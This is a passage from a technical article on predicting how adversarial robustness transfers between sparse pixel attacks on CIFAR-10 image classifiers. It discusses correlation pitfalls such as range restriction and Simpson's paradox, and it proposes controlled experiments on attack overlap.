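In a third experiment, Lucas and colleagues used the proxies to decide which detectors to keep training. They fitted the regression on 27 training configurations and began training the other 98. After each of the first two epochs, they discarded any detector that was too inaccurate, then discarded at least the less promising half of the rest.

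| Stage | Detectors | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| After epoch 1 | 98 | 0.86 |
| After epoch 2 | 28 | 0.64 |
| After epoch 3 | 12 | 0.06 |

A likely cause is that the surviving detectors were too similar to each other. If the predictions are right on average and their errors are unrelated to the predicted values, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

where s is the standard deviation of the predictions and e that of the errors. For example, s = 0.25 and e = 0.15 give r = 0.86. Halving s to 0.125 while leaving the errors unchanged gives r = 0.64. The predictor is just as accurate for each detector, but the detectors now differ less from one another.

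With the same errors, narrowing alone could explain the last figure, a correlation of 0.06, only if s were about 0.009, which would make the 12 predictions almost identical. But a correlation from 12 detectors is very uncertain. Its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to 0.61, and a true value near the top of that range would require little more narrowing than the second stage did.

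Measurement noise could also contribute. With 100 test programs, a detector with a robustness of 0.8 has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which could easily change the order of 12 similar detectors. The regression may also have been less accurate for strong detectors than for weak ones. Plotting its errors against predicted robustness would help distinguish that explanation from the effect of a narrower range of robustness.

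The filter was still useful because the process found a detector as robust as the best of the original 375, using 219 epochs of training instead of 375. Predictions can be good enough to reject poor candidates even if they are too imprecise to rank the remaining ones.

A single correlation over all attack pairs can overstate how well overlap predicts transfer. If half the pairs have almost no overlap and show no transfer, the correlation may be high even if overlap can't rank the useful training attacks. An experimenter should therefore also report the correlation for just the pairs with substantial transfer.

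### Measures that fail across training set-ups

A measure can predict well in one set of experiments and fail when the training method changes. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, a much larger study, Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks to test which measures predict the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. They varied eight choices, including the architecture, the training method and the number of attack steps. Both accuracies were measured with the same ℓ∞ attack, so the study concerns transfer to new images, not to new attacks.

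The comparison used Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which is the share of network pairs that the measure ranks in the same order as the gap, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. Boundary thickness, which measures the width of the region between two predicted classes, had a τ of −0.02 over all the networks. But it correlated strongly with the gap among networks that used standard adversarial training, the only kind compared in the study that proposed it.

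Other measures depended on the architecture. One based on the size of the network's weights had a τ of 0.18 overall and 0.37 on average within a single architecture. Larger architectures have larger totals, so comparing totals across architectures is misleading.

Some strong correlations also nearly disappeared after a suitable control. A measure of how confidently the network classified attacked training images had a τ of 0.79. This fell to 0.13 when Kim and colleagues controlled for the main competing explanation by comparing only networks with similar losses on those images. The size of the input gradient had a weaker correlation, with a τ of −0.42, but it changed only to −0.35 under the same control.

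They also warn of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. These invented results show how it could affect overlap:

| Training budget | Overlap rates | Robust accuracies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 40, 37, 34 |
| 120 pixels | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 62, 59, 56 |

At each budget, more overlap goes with lower accuracy. Across all six networks, however, the network with more overlap has higher accuracy in 9 of the 15 pairs, and τ is 0.2. This trend is positive because a larger budget raises both overlap and accuracy. Zhong and colleagues measured overlap for one network at each of three budgets, so their measurements can't rule out this kind of pattern.

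### Testing overlap across many attack pairs

A convincing test of overlap would need many sparse attacks with different search methods, pixel budgets and shapes, such as scattered pixels, rows and patches. An experiment on this scale is feasible, since Dai and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with and without regularisation on 144 combinations of initial and new attack.

The experimenter would train several networks against each of 12 attacks, using different random seeds, and train some ordinary networks for comparison. They would test every network on every attack, computing the perturbations afresh for that network, to measure robustness transfer, as defined in the first section, for each pair of training and test attacks. Before adversarial training, they would calculate overlap on the ordinary networks and correct it for chance, and they would record the prediction before measuring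 transfer. Overlap on the adversarially trained networks would be a separate quantity, useful for explaining transfer.

The 132 pairs wouldn't be independent, since each attack appears in 22 of them. Holding out random pairs would let the predictor learn that one training attack is generally good or one test attack generally weak. It is better to hold out whole attacks. If 3 of the 12 are held out, the pairs divide as follows:

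| Attacks in the pair | Number of pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Both familiar | 72 | Fitting |
| One familiar, one new | 54 | Testing on partly new pairs |
| Both new | 6 | Testing on entirely new pairs |

Repeating the process with different attacks held out would give more than six entirely new pairs.

Overlap would then have to improve on a simpler predictor that used these controls:

- **Budget.** The number of positions each attack may change affects both chance overlap and the severity of training.
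- **Attack strength.** The success rate of each attack on the same ordinary network shows how harmful it is before any adversarial training.
- **Clean accuracy.** A network that misclassifies many unaltered images can't have high robust accuracy.

The main result would be how much adding overlap as a predictor reduced the prediction error on held-out attacks. Feature variation, logit distance and the success rate of a low-compute attack should be tested the same way. A correlation between overlap and transfer would matter little if that attack's success rate predicted transfer better with the same compute.

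Clean accuracy is partly a result of the training attack. If attacking certain pixels during training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, adjusting for clean accuracy removes some of the attack's real effect. The experimenter should therefore report results with and without the adjustment. Clean accuracy is also unknown until the model has been trained, so a prediction made before training can't use it.

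### Varying overlap at a fixed budget

Even if overlap predicts transfer well, shared positions might not cause it, since overlap could correlate with some other property of the attacks. A controlled experiment could test this by varying which positions the attacks share while keeping the budget fixed.

One design randomly divides the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image into two halves, P and Q. The test attack may change any 20 pixels in P. The training attack may also change 20 pixels, but must choose them from a set of 512 that varies between groups of networks:

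| Group | Available pixels from P | Available pixels from Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 512 |
| 2 | 128 | 384 |
| 3 | 256 | 256 |
| 4 | 384 | 128 |
| 5 | 512 | 0 |

Every group has the same training budget and the same number of available pixels. Because the division is random and differs between networks, neither half should be systematically easier to attack. If robustness transfers through shared positions, accuracy under the test attack should rise from group 1 to group 5. If group 1 does as well as group 5, robustness must transfer in some other way, perhaps through the weights a convolutional network uses at every location.

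When pixels are split into halves at random, many pixels in P are next to pixels in Q, so training on Q might protect P through its neighbours. Repeating the experiment with 8 × 8 blocks assigned to each half, instead of individual pixels, would reduce this effect. If accuracy rose across the groups only with blocks, the general region of an attack would matter more than its exact pixels.

This design controls which pixels are available, but the two attacks could still pick different pixels within P. A stricter version would control the masks. For each training image, the experimenter would run the test attack to get a 20-pixel mask, then find a second successful mask that shares no pixels with it. During training, the experimenter would perturb n pixels from the first mask and 20 − n from the second, searching only for the most harmful colours. Setting n to 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 would fix the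 overlap rate on the current network at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Mixed masks might be weaker than either original, because some pixels can fool a network only in combination. The experimenter would need to measure the training attack's success rate in each group and adjust the number of steps until the rates matched. Otherwise, a difference between the groups could reflect attack strength.

Each group would also need several networks. If robust accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, detecting a 5-point difference between two groups 80% of the time takes about 10 networks per group.

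The final evaluation should include an attack that may change any 20 pixels in the image. In the experiment with two halves, training on P might protect P and leave Q exposed. The restricted test would then show that robustness transfers to attacks on the positions used in training, and the unrestricted attack would show that an adaptive attacker can avoid those positions.
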